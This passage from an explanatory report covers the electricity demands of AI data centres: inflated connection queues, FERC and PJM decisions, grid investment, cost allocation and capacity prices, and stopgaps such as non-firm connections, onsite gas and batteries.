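In PJM's territory, which includes the world's largest cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, large users apply to their local utility. The utilities report the load they expect to PJM, which reviews it for its annual forecast. In January 2025, PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that. The 30 GW is not comparable with the 474 GW in Texas, because the utilities and PJM have already discounted the raw requests, but it is still close to a fifth of PJM's present peak of around 160 GW.

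Great Britain's queue is more like the one in Texas. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported in February 2026 that the queue of demand projects had grown from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. About 140 data-centre projects accounted for some 50 GW of this, slightly more than the country's peak demand of about 45 GW. Ofgem was consulting on ways to remove speculative projects and let viable ones move ahead.

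The British queue tripled in seven months, and the Texan one nearly quadrupled in the eleven months to November 2025. Britain and Texas have very different rules, electricity prices and planning systems, so lax entry requirements in Texas can't fully explain the growth. In both places, developers were responding to the same surge in demand for AI computing, and probably also to seeing other developers apply.

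### What the federal regulator decided

In October 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked a rarely used power to ask FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider a single set of national rules for connecting large electricity users to the interstate transmission system. Until then, states and local utilities had mostly set the terms for connecting electricity users, while FERC had overseen connections for power plants.

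FERC dealt with some regional questions first. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules for large users that connect at the site of a power plant. In January 2026 it approved a faster process in the Southwest Power Pool for large loads and the new plants that serve them, according to a FERC statement.

On 18 June 2026, the same day that Texas approved Batch Zero, FERC decided against a national rule and told the regional grid operators to write their own policies for connecting data centres and other large users faster (Goldberg (2026), in *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*). The orders went to all six regional operators under FERC's jurisdiction and concern loads of 20 MW or more, according to the utility consultant Russ Hissom. They do not cover ERCOT.

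FERC issued the orders under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which allows it to change a grid operator's existing terms if it finds them unreasonable. Hissom considers this faster than ordinary rulemaking and harder to challenge in court. He expects large users to pay more of the cost of upgrades and the backlog to shrink. Whether the backlog shrinks depends on the rules each operator writes. Six separate sets of rules can suit local conditions better than one, but they also let developers apply in several regions and compare the offers. A national register of requests would have made these duplicates much easier to find.

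### From a queue to a forecast

ERCOT's preliminary forecast of April 2026, which took connection requests at close to face value, put peak demand at 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the record. Large loads accounted for over 250,000 MW of that. ERCOT published the figure because its procedures required it, but said at the time that it was wrong.

A better forecast has to discount the queue in stages. The table below does this for 100 GW of requests, under three sets of assumptions.

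| Capacity remaining (GW) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the queue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With a qualifying study and model (41%) | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Without duplicates (60%, 80% or 90% remains) | 25 | 33 | 37 |
| With a developer who commits money (30%, 50% or 75%) | 7.4 | 16 | 28 |
| Connected by the target year (50%, 67% or 90%) | 3.7 | 11 | 25 |
| Actually in use (44%, 55% or 65%) | 1.6 | 6 | 16 |

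The 41% is the measured share of capacity that was eligible for Batch Zero in July. The percentages in the last row are also measured. They are the shares of approved load in use in June 2026 and autumn 2025, and the share that sites had reached at their all-time peaks by April 2026. The three steps in between are assumptions, because no load queue this large has existed long enough to provide a record. Power plants offer a rough comparison for the 50%, since developers later withdrew 43% of the plant capacity that had signed connection agreements.

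At the middle rate, the 474 GW in Texas would produce about 28 GW of running load, seven times the June 2026 level. The low and high rates give about 8 GW and 77 GW. This range is too wide to be of much use in deciding how many power lines to build, and nearly all of the spread comes from the three steps that have no data.

The calculation may also be too pessimistic. Some of the projects without a study will enter Batch 1 and could be running in the early 2030s. The steps also overlap, because a developer with four duplicate requests may have paid for a study of only one. Removing duplicates at the next step would then discount the same requests twice.

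ERCOT considered a similar method, multiplying requests by the share of past data-centre projects that switched on as expected, but chose to base its forecast on the loads that qualify for Batch Zero. This uses evidence about individual projects rather than an estimated average, but with up to 205 GW eligible, the forecast could still be far too high. From 2027, a stricter state rule will exclude large loads without a signed connection agreement. That will remove most speculative requests, but also real projects that sign later, which is a problem for planners who need to start a transmission line at least five years before anyone uses it.

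The start dates in a queue call for as much caution as the megawatts, because developers name the date they would like, usually before anyone has studied whether the grid can meet it. When the Texas queue stood at just over 200 GW, 80 requests were for more than 1 GW each, and most projects were meant to start by the second quarter of 2028 (Henry, in *Large Load Update*). But Batch Zero will only allocate capacity from 2028 onwards, and many of the projects now in the queue will need new lines.

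Connection requests are better evidence of where developers want to build than of total demand. If twenty developers apply around one substation, most may be speculating, but the utility learns that the land, fibre connections and gas supply there are attractive. The national total is less reliable because a project that has applied in Texas, Virginia and Ohio is counted three times.

For the next year or so, a forecaster can look only at sites near the end of the connection process. ERCOT must assess a site's effect on grid stability before it can switch on. In August 2026, ERCOT expected to assess six large loads totalling 1,959 MW for sites starting in early 2027, and up to 17 totalling 6,874 MW for those starting in spring. Adding the 17 sites held up by the audit gives up to 40 sites and about 15.4 GW. If they eventually use 44% of their capacity, as existing sites did in June, the power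 drawn by large loads in Texas will rise from 4 GW to nearly 11 GW.

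## What will it cost to expand the grids, and what besides money slows the work?

The world will need to spend about $600 billion a year on electricity grids by 2030, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026*. That is 50% more than the agency's figure for current spending, $400 billion a year. The money pays for transmission lines, substations and distribution networks (the lower-voltage lines that bring power to homes and businesses). It covers new capacity and the replacement of old equipment, but not power plants.

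Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers $260 billion in 2025* reports that in May 2026 the IEA expected grid spending to rise nearly 20% that year, to around $550 billion. That implies about $460 billion in 2025, so the $400 billion figure probably refers to an earlier year or a narrower definition of grid spending. If both figures use the same definition, spending in 2026 would reach three quarters of the required increase four years early.

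Higher prices also absorb some of the extra money. The IEA found that key grid components had nearly doubled in price over five years. If equipment makes up half of a project's cost, doubling its price raises the total by 50%, so $600 billion would buy only as much grid as $400 billion did before.

The World Energy Outlook of November 2026 gives little reason to lower the estimate. Evans noted that its main scenarios hardly changed from the year before. *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* (2026), a summary by the World Resources Institute, describes grids as struggling to keep up with surging demand.

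Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about a third more than the whole world spends on grids. Most of the money is for data centres and the machines in them, and the rest is for warehouses and other assets. The chips may be obsolete in about five years, while a transmission line lasts 40 years or more.

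### How much of the need comes from AI

Most of the growth in electricity demand comes from uses other than AI. The IEA forecasts that demand will grow by 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030 as industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres use more power. Emerging economies account for nearly 80% of the increase, and China alone for close to half.

Growth at that rate adds about 5,500 TWh by 2030 to the 28,600 TWh used in 2025. The IEA's April projection has data centres' use rising from 485 TWh to 950 TWh. That increase of 465 TWh is about a twelfth of the total increase. If the extra $200 billion a year of grid spending were divided in the same proportion, data centres would account for about $17 billion a year.

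The IEA wanted this much spent on grids even before the AI boom had much effect on electricity forecasts. In 2023, its *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link* called for grid investment to double to more than $600 billion a year by 2030, mainly to connect renewable power. Argus Media reported from the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook that investment in power plants had grown by almost 70% since 2015, while grid spending had grown less than half as fast.

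In the United States, however, the IEA expects data centres to account for around half of the growth in electricity demand through 2030. A single large site can also require a new power line even where total demand is growing slowly.

### Plans in the United States, Europe and China

The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of America's investor-owned utilities, said in 2025 that its members planned to invest more than $1.1 trillion over five years. The European Commission estimated in December 2025 that EU grids would need €1.2 trillion by 2040. *European Union Grid Investment Could Reach $120 Billion Annually* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports a more recent and higher IEA figure for the EU of $120 billion a year through 2040. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's network, announced a 4 trillion yuan programme in January 2026, about 40% more than in its previous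 five-year plan.

| Plan or estimate | Period | Average per year | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investor-owned utilities | 2025–2029 | $220 billion | Includes power plants and gas networks |
| European Commission | To 2040 | About €80 billion | Transmission and distribution |
| IEA, for the EU | To 2040 | $120 billion | Grids |
| State Grid, China | 2026–2030 | About $115 billion | All the company's fixed assets, but not the far south of China |

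The American figure looks largest mainly because it covers more than the grid. Roughly half of the utilities' capital spending in recent years has gone to electric lines and substations, so the comparable amount would be about $110 billion a year.

The figures also differ in how firm they are. State Grid's programme is the budget of a single company that can carry it out. American utilities need state regulators to approve much of their spending, and earning a profit on what they build gives them a reason to plan generously. The European figures are estimates of need, and nobody has committed the whole sum.

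About €730 billion of the Commission's €1.2 trillion is for distribution networks, which large data centres hardly use. Much of Europe's grid spending will therefore do little to shorten their wait for a connection.

### Why more money does not build lines much faster

The consultancy Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) describes capital for the power sector as abundant and physical construction as the main difficulty. The IEA estimates that new high-voltage lines take seven years or more. Upgrades to existing lines can be quicker and cheaper.

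Much of that time goes on permits. A power line may cross hundreds of properties and several jurisdictions, and a refusal anywhere along the route can hold up the whole project. The communities it crosses often get little benefit from it. A data centre needs the consent of only one local government, and its developer can go elsewhere if refused. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and started construction in 2023. In Germany, protests against pylons led legislators to favour underground cables for SuedLink, a north–south line once due in 2022. Its builders now expect to finish in 2028.

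Waiting for equipment also slows the work. In 2025 the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* put the wait for cables at two to three years and for large power transformers at up to four. The research firm Wood Mackenzie gave an average of 128 weeks for power transformers in the United States that year. A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes, and its maker usually designs it for a particular substation. Workers wind much of the copper by hand around a core of special electrical steel, which only a few mills produce. A utility could order a transformer before it has its permits, but if the route or voltage changes, it may be left with a very expensive machine that is unsuitable for the project.

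Rystad Energy found that transformer makers added 86 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of capacity in 2025 and expects annual additions to rise towards 160 GVA through 2028, with the United States accounting for nearly 40% of the expansion. One GVA of transformer capacity can handle roughly 1 GW. A data centre needs transformers with a total capacity several times its own demand, because its power passes through several in turn. The same factories also supply power plants, cities and industry.

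Manufacturers of grid equipment have to consider demand after the boom. A factory that takes three years to build and another ten to pay for itself would need strong orders until about 2040, but connection queues are a poor guide to demand even in 2030. Rystad Energy expects less than half of the announced power demand from data centres to materialise by 2035. If manufacturers built enough factories for all of it, many would stand idle. They therefore prefer to expand in steps and ask large customers to reserve production years ahead, which keeps lead times long.

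The supply of skilled labour also grows slowly. An American line worker's apprenticeship usually lasts about four years, and engineers who can design substations or run grid studies take longer to train. A utility can attract workers from its neighbours by offering higher pay, but the national workforce doesn't grow until more apprentices finish.

### Who pays if the data centre never comes

A utility normally pays for a new line with borrowed money and its shareholders' capital, then recovers the cost from customers over decades. The regulator decides how much the utility may collect, including a profit, and how to divide the bill among households, businesses and industry. In some regions, including PJM, customers in several states share the cost of large transmission lines, so a household may help pay for a line that serves data centres in another state.

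Suppose a utility with two million other customers spends $1 billion on lines and a substation for a single 1 GW data centre and recovers the cost over 40 years. In the first year it must collect $25 million towards the investment and about $75 million for interest, profit, tax and maintenance, or about $100 million in total. At full size, the data centre would pay $120 million a year in network charges.

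| First-year result | Arrives at 1 GW | Arrives at 500 MW | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre pays | $120 million | $60 million | Nothing |
| Effect on all other customers | Save $20 million | Pay $40 million | Pay $100 million |
| Effect on each other customer | Saves $10 | Pays $20 | Pays $50 |

The other customers gain a little if the forecast is right and lose several times as much if it is wrong. A regulator can refuse to let the utility recover the cost of a careless investment, and then shareholders take the loss. But customers usually pay if the utility had a signed request and a reasonable forecast.

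The simplest protection is to make the developer pay the $1 billion before construction starts. Many utilities already require this for the short link that only one customer uses. Upfront payment is harder to justify for a larger upgrade that will also serve others, and smaller developers may not be able to raise the money.

A growing number of American regulators have instead approved special tariffs, which set prices and conditions, for large electricity users. Ohio adopted one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. It requires new data centres of more than 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they can afford the project, and they must pay a fee if they leave early. Virginia approved 14-year contracts, starting in 2027, that require Dominion Energy's largest new customers to pay for at least 85%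 of their contracted demand for transmission and distribution and at least 60% for generation.

With an 85% minimum, the data centre in the example pays at least $102 million a year. If it is built at half the planned size, its payment still covers the $100 million cost of the upgrade. If it is never built, the company that signed the contract owes the same amount, but can pay only if it still has money. Developers often set up a separate company for each project, so regulators also ask for collateral or a guarantee from the parent company.

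The minimum payment also makes inflated requests expensive. Under AEP Ohio's terms, a 1 GW customer that used 44% of its capacity, as large loads in Texas did in June 2026, would pay for 850 MW while using 440 MW. After Ohio approved the tariff, AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centres shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

These contracts still end long before the equipment wears out. After 12 years, the utility in the example has recovered $300 million of its $1 billion investment. If the data centre then closes, $700 million remains for the other customers to pay. The loss is smaller if a new factory or another data centre can use the same connection, which is more likely near a growing city than in a remote area with cheap land.

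### What the PJM auction shows about prices

A special tariff can assign the cost of a line to the customer who needs it, but that customer can still raise the price of power for everyone else. The clearest evidence comes from PJM, which holds auctions to secure enough power plants. Plant owners offer to be available in a future year, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity or reaches a price limit. Every accepted plant receives the same price per megawatt per day. Utilities and other suppliers pay these capacity charges and pass them on to customers, in addition to the price of electricity.

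PJM's capacity auction for the year from June 2024 cleared at $28.92 per megawatt-day. The latest, held in July 2026 for the year from June 2028, cleared at the maximum of $325, according to PJM (2026). OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* reports that this was the third auction in a row to reach the cap, and that the price was 2.5% below the previous result only because the cap had fallen. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, and $776.69 around Chicago, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*.

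The capacity PJM bought is worth $16.4 billion a year at $325, and would be worth about $28 billion at the uncapped price. Customers don't pay the full auction value, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts at other prices. But customers who are exposed to the auction price face a large increase. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimated that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW industrial customer would rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reported.

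PJM's independent market monitor attributes to data centres $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost and nearly half of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions (Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). A fairly small addition to demand can have such a large effect because all plants receive the same price. An increase of $10 per megawatt-day adds about $500 million a year to the cost of the 138 GW that PJM bought, and a 1 GW data centre pays less than 1% of that increase.

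The charge hardly matters to the data centre. At $325 per megawatt-day, 1 GW of capacity costs about $119 million a year, while a site such as Abilene costs $32 billion. A price high enough to make households and factories use less electricity will not discourage an AI company.

The high price has not produced many new power plants either. PJM bought only 525 MW from new plants and improvements to existing ones, and fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The auction took place less than two years before the delivery year, too late for most developers to start a new plant, and gas turbine makers have about three years of orders to fill. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7%, so the shortfall raises the risk of blackouts in extreme conditions but does not make a shortage certain.

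Boswall and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, mostly blame PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026), they reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells energy data to companies in the AI industry, which would prefer this explanation. Both this explanation and the market monitor's can be true, because data centres increased demand and the auction's design affects how far prices rise in response.

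Some of that demand is also only a forecast, so customers can pay more because of data centres that nobody has built. PJM scheduled the next auction for December 2026, but in November state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked for a delay until PJM had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Removing them would lower the price for everyone else, but it would leave PJM with too little capacity if the data centres arrive without their own power supply.

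PJM responded by planning a separate "backstop" purchase of new capacity. It told FERC that data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 and that the plan would work only if states protected ordinary customers from the cost (Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase, which it had planned to open on 30 September (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

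### When data centres raise bills and when they lower them

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* finds that rising demand need not raise electricity prices if the right policies and investment are in place. It adds that large data centres often need new power plants and grid upgrades because they grow so quickly in one place.

Most of a network's costs are fixed, so a customer who uses spare capacity spreads them over more sales. If the data centre in the earlier example needed no upgrade, its entire $120 million a year would go towards the existing network, and each of the other two million customers could save $60 a year. They save $10 with the $1 billion upgrade and pay $40 more with a $2 billion one. They break even at $1.2 billion, assuming the data centre arrives at full size and stays.

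Evidence from American states supports the optimistic case, at least for the recent past. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, Wiser and colleagues (2025) found that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Many of those states still had spare generation and grid capacity. PJM no longer has enough generation, so another gigawatt of demand there raises the price of capacity even if the local wires can carry it.

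A data centre's steady consumption helps lower other customers' bills because it brings in revenue at every hour. But running around the clock also adds to the region's peak demand. Bills are most likely to fall if the data centre connects where there is spare capacity, or if it can cut its demand at peak times.

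## How can data centres get power before new lines are built?

The IEA puts the cost of a leading AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so a finished 1 GW site without electricity would leave $40 billion to $50 billion of investment idle. Developers are therefore willing to accept power that is more expensive or less convenient than an ordinary grid connection if it comes sooner. They can agree to use less at peak times, rely on utilities to get more capacity from existing lines, or generate their own.

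### What a year's delay costs

A hypothetical 1 GW site costs $45 billion, of which $30 billion is for servers that last five years. If the site is complete but has no electricity, the servers lose $6 billion of their value in a year. Capital at 8% costs another $3.6 billion. A year's delay therefore costs about $9.6 billion, or $26 million a day, before any lost profit.

A company that learns of the delay early can order its servers later or send them to another site. Then only the remaining $15 billion sits idle, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year plus the profit the site would have earned.

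Getting power sooner costs less than waiting for it. At an average load of 70%, the site uses about 6.1 TWh a year. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* puts grid electricity for large industrial users at as little as $60 per megawatt-hour in Texas and Louisiana. Power from an onsite gas plant costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if its turbines are available only 85% of the time. At $200, the site would pay about $860 million a year more than for grid power. The savings from avoiding a one-year delay would cover that premium for 11 years if the servers would otherwise sit idle, or for 17 months at the lower estimate of the delay's cost.

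### How a non-firm connection works

Suppose the lines into a town can safely deliver 1,000 MW, even if one fails. On the hottest days, existing customers use up to 900 MW. A developer asks for 300 MW for a data centre. For a firm connection, engineers add 300 MW to the 900 MW peak, find the lines 200 MW short, and require an upgrade that could take years. With a non-firm connection, the data centre can start without the upgrade but must reduce its load when less than 300 MW is free. The table shows one of the hottest days.

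| Time | Existing customers (MW) | Free capacity (MW) | Data centre takes (MW) | Cut (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–06:00 | 500 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| 06:00–12:00 | 650 | 350 | 300 | 0 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 700 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 16:00–17:00 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 17:00–19:00 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 19:00–20:00 | 800 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 20:00–24:00 | 600 | 400 | 300 | 0 |

The data centre uses 600 MWh less that day, a cut of 8% from the 7,200 MWh it would otherwise have used. If the year has ten such days and demand stays lower on the rest, the cuts total 40 hours and 6,000 MWh, only 0.23% of what the site could use in a year.

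The limit often applies only until the utility finishes the upgrade. In some places the site would have to cut back only after a power line or power plant had failed, which may not happen for years. The developer still needs to know the maximum number of hours it could have to cut back and how much notice it will get, because its lenders and customers will ask.

Some American utilities and grid operators already offer such terms. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, the Californian utility PG&E has a pilot called Flex Connect, and FERC has approved a non-firm transmission service for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool. But data-centre companies and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines in June 2026, according to *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026).

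### How much flexible load could American grids take?

The best-known estimate comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025). It covers 22 grid areas that account for 95% of peak demand in the continental United States. The researchers used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 to find each area's highest summer and winter peaks. They assumed that because planners had prepared the system for those peaks, it could serve the same demand in any other hour of that season.

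They then added a constant new load, *L*, to every hour. If existing demand in an hour is *D* and the seasonal peak is *P*, the new load must be cut by max(0, *D* + *L* − *P*). The curtailment rate is the total of these cuts over a year divided by the energy the new load could use in that year. For each area, they found the *L* at which this rate, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen limit.

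| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load possible (GW) | Hours with some cut per year | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

A limit of 0.25% equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Because most cuts are partial, they are spread over 85 hours and average about a quarter of the new load. In 88% of those hours, at least half of the new load could keep running.

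At the 0.5% limit, PJM could take 18 GW, MISO 15 GW, and ERCOT and the Southwest Power Pool 10 GW each. But PJM expected 30 GW of data-centre growth by 2030, and 65 GW qualified for the most advanced class in Texas's Batch Zero study.

A separate IEA analysis found a similar result worldwide. If data centres were flexible for 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year, current electricity systems would have room for all the data centre capacity the IEA projects through 2035.

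The most serious objection to the Duke estimate is that it leaves out the limits of power lines and substations. A region may have 10 GW to spare while the substation beside a proposed data centre has none. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their results as an accurate figure for the load that could connect. Their estimate also leaves out how quickly power plants can start and change their output.

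The method could also underestimate the room available on the grid, because it leaves out the planners' reserve. This argument is weaker now than in early 2025, at least in PJM, which failed to buy its full reserve in July 2026.

Running 76 GW of new load almost all year would take close to 657 TWh of electricity, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Existing plants would have to run for many more hours and burn more fuel. The study shows that much of the equipment needed already exists, but it does not show that the electricity would be cheap or clean.

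Cutting a data centre's load leaves expensive AI chips idle, which is another common objection, but the loss is small beside that from a year's delay. For the $45 billion site, an hour of complete shutdown wastes about $1.1 million in capital and depreciation, or $24 million a year at the 0.25% limit and $96 million at 1%. The loss would still be smaller than that from a year's delay if the lost computing were worth several times its cost. The objection is stronger once a site is connected, because the operator then gains little by cutting its load. For this reason, the IEA expects faster connections to attract data centres more than payments for reducing demand.

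### Can AI data centres reduce their load on request?

A data centre can run its own generators or batteries to draw less from the grid without slowing its computers. It can also briefly reduce cooling. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that cooling uses 30% to 40% of a data centre's energy, but efficient AI sites use far less, so they have less to save. For deeper cuts, the operator has to slow the chips, postpone work or move it to another site.

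Training a model is the easiest work to postpone, because no user is waiting for an answer. A company can save the model's progress, pause the run and resume a few hours later. Answering users' requests is harder to delay, though a company with several data centres can send some requests to another site. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, attributes about 30% of a model's yearly energy use to training and 60% to answering requests, according to Norris and colleagues.

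Some operators do not control the computers in their buildings. A landlord that rents space to several companies may not know which of their computing jobs can wait, and its contracts may impose penalties for interruptions. These problems and low payments have kept most data centres out of programmes that pay customers to reduce their electricity demand.

Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the American Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. It has since signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to shift or reduce demand when the grid is under most strain, according to Duke's Nicholas Institute. One cryptocurrency miner in Texas at times cut its load by 95%, and in one month it earned more from doing so than from mining Bitcoin. But its record is weak evidence that AI services could do the same, because a miner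 can stop instantly without affecting any users.

In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing flexible jobs while protecting urgent ones. That cut is close to the average depth in the Duke study. But the cluster drew well under a megawatt, and a campus a thousand times larger may run one training job across most of its chips.

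Larger tests are beginning. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI promised to reduce power use during grid emergencies at the American campuses it develops directly (Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). The company is testing its programme in Georgia, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*. A utility planner would need to see such a site cut its power use repeatedly, including during a multi-day heatwave, before excluding its load from the peak demand the utility plans for.

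### Getting more out of existing lines

In *Electricity 2026*, the IEA estimates that faster methods could free enough grid capacity for 1,200 to 1,600 GW of advanced-stage projects in connection queues worldwide. Non-firm agreements account for 750 to 900 GW of this, and technical improvements to the grid for the other 450 to 700 GW. Most of these projects may be power plants and batteries, so the total is a poor guide to how many gigawatts of data centres could connect. More generation would still help data centres in regions that are short of it.

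The cheapest improvements use sensors and software. The amount of power a line can carry usually depends on heat, because a hot wire expands and sags towards the ground. Utilities often set a fixed limit that assumes hot weather and little wind. Dynamic line rating adjusts the limit to actual conditions, so the line can carry more when wind cools it. Operators can also redirect power from full lines to lines with spare capacity, either by opening and closing switches (topology optimisation) or with electronic devices that control the flow.

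Other methods involve more construction. A battery can take over briefly when a line fails, which lets the operator load the lines more heavily in normal times. In reconductoring, crews replace the wires on existing towers with ones that can carry more power. Voltage uprating increases the power a line can carry at the same current but requires new transformers and often taller towers.

| Method | Extra capacity | Share of world grid where usable | Lead time (years) |
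|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 20–30% | 5–15% | 1–2 |
| Topology optimisation | 5–15% | 10–20% | 1–2 |
| Power flow control | 10–20% | 10–20% | 2–3 |
| Batteries as grid equipment | 30–40% | 1–5% | 2–3 |
| Reconductoring | 50–100% | 1–5% | 3–4 |
| Voltage uprating | 100–200% | 1–5% | 4–7 |
| New high-voltage line | – | – | 7 or more |

These IEA figures cannot be added together, because several methods relieve the same limit. The gains are also smaller when averaged across the whole grid. At the midpoint of both ranges, dynamic line rating adds 25% to the capacity of a tenth of the network, or 2.5% overall. It helps a data centre only if the lines delaying its connection are in that tenth.

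In the earlier example, the 1,000 MW lines would have to carry 1,200 MW to give the data centre a firm connection. A 20% gain from dynamic line rating would be just enough, but the gain is smallest on hot, still days, when demand for air conditioning is high. The utility could use dynamic line rating to cut the data centre's power less often under a non-firm agreement, but could not safely promise the full 300 MW at all times. Reconductoring would give the data centre a firm connection in three or four years.

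Many utilities also have a financial reason to prefer new lines, because they earn a profit on what they build. A utility that avoids building $500 million of new lines by spending $20 million on sensors and software may earn less for its shareholders, unless the regulator rewards the saving.

### Why an onsite gas plant needs spare turbines

A developer that builds its own gas plant can avoid waiting for lines, but it has to provide the reliability that a grid gets from hundreds of power plants. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Individual gas turbines are available for only 85% to 95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance.

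The IEA finds that developers must build 30% to 70% more onsite capacity than the site needs, and a simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose a 1 GW data centre has 20 turbines of 50 MW. If each is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, all 20 will be available only 36% of the time. With 26 turbines (1.3 GW), the plant would fall short for about two hours a year, which batteries and backup generators could cover. If each turbine is available only 85% of the time, the plant needs about 33 turbines (1.65 GW) for similar reliability.

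Spare turbines won't help if the site's only gas pipeline fails, so the developer may need to store liquid fuel or add diesel generators as well.

Onsite plants also have trouble following rapid changes in an AI site's demand. The IEA describes a group of AI servers whose load rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A 50 MW turbine derived from an aircraft engine can change its output by about 25 MW a minute, so it would need almost a minute to follow that rise. On a large grid, thousands of other machines help absorb such a jump, but a site off the grid depends on its batteries.

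At the IEA's turbine prices of $1,450 to $2,500 per kilowatt, 1.5 GW of capacity costs $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion, or at most 8% of the cost of the $45 billion site. In Europe, fuel is a larger obstacle. Gas prices there averaged about three times the low American price the IEA assumes, and reliable onsite power would cost $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average of $150 that industrial users pay for grid power.

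### Turbine orders and projects under construction

Even buyers who can pay for gas turbines may wait five years or more for delivery. Worldwide orders rose by 70% in 2025, to their highest level in 25 years. American customers ordered about 54 GW, a little over 40% of the total, which implies world orders of around 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50 to 60 GW a year.

Data centres are not the main cause of the turbine shortage. Only about 10% of the American orders were for turbines to power data centres directly, although utilities ordered others partly to serve them. GE Vernova plans to raise its annual output to 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens Energy to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. Both are expanding within existing factories because, after years of weak orders, they don't want to build new factories that could end up empty.

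Some developers turn to smaller turbines, piston engines or fuel cells. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity without burning it. Manufacturers of this equipment are expanding too, but from a low base. Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, planned to reach a production capacity of 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

Construction has not started on most onsite power projects. The IEA reported in April 2026 that developers had 5.6 GW under construction for data centres, more than 70 GW in development and another 21 GW proposed. It also tracked 63 plants, totalling 50 GW, by satellite. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the share of that capacity with no visible work fell from nearly 90% to 75%. The share where crews were preparing the ground rose from 1% to 10%, and the share with visible buildings rose from 6% to 11%. The completed share stayed at about 5%.

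*Key questions on energy and AI*, a June presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), gave the American pipeline as 47 GW. This is about half the earlier total, but the two counts may use different definitions, so the difference is not evidence that developers cancelled half the projects.

The largest completed example of a data centre running on onsite gas is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI installed more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025 to run the site while it waited for a grid connection. It reduced the number of turbines after a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries came into use. Colossus shows that onsite gas can get a large AI data centre running early. It is weaker evidence that data centres can stay off the grid permanently, since xAI connected as soon as it could.

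The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States. Because some turbines would be spares, that capacity would serve 9 to 20 GW of demand. Even the high forecast is about a quarter of the capacity that developers have announced.

### What batteries can add

Nearly every data centre has batteries that keep the servers running for a few minutes until backup generators start. Larger batteries can run part of the site for hours and reduce what it takes from the grid at peak times. Data centres had about 5 GW of these larger systems in 2025, and the IEA expects 20 to 25 GW by 2030, including 10 to 12 GW in the United States.

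In the non-firm example, a battery able to supply 200 MW and store a little over 600 MWh would cover the entire cut, so the computers could run normally through every peak. The site could recharge it after midnight, when 200 MW of the lines' capacity is still free. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, the battery would cost about $150 million, or roughly 1% of the cost of a 300 MW AI data centre.

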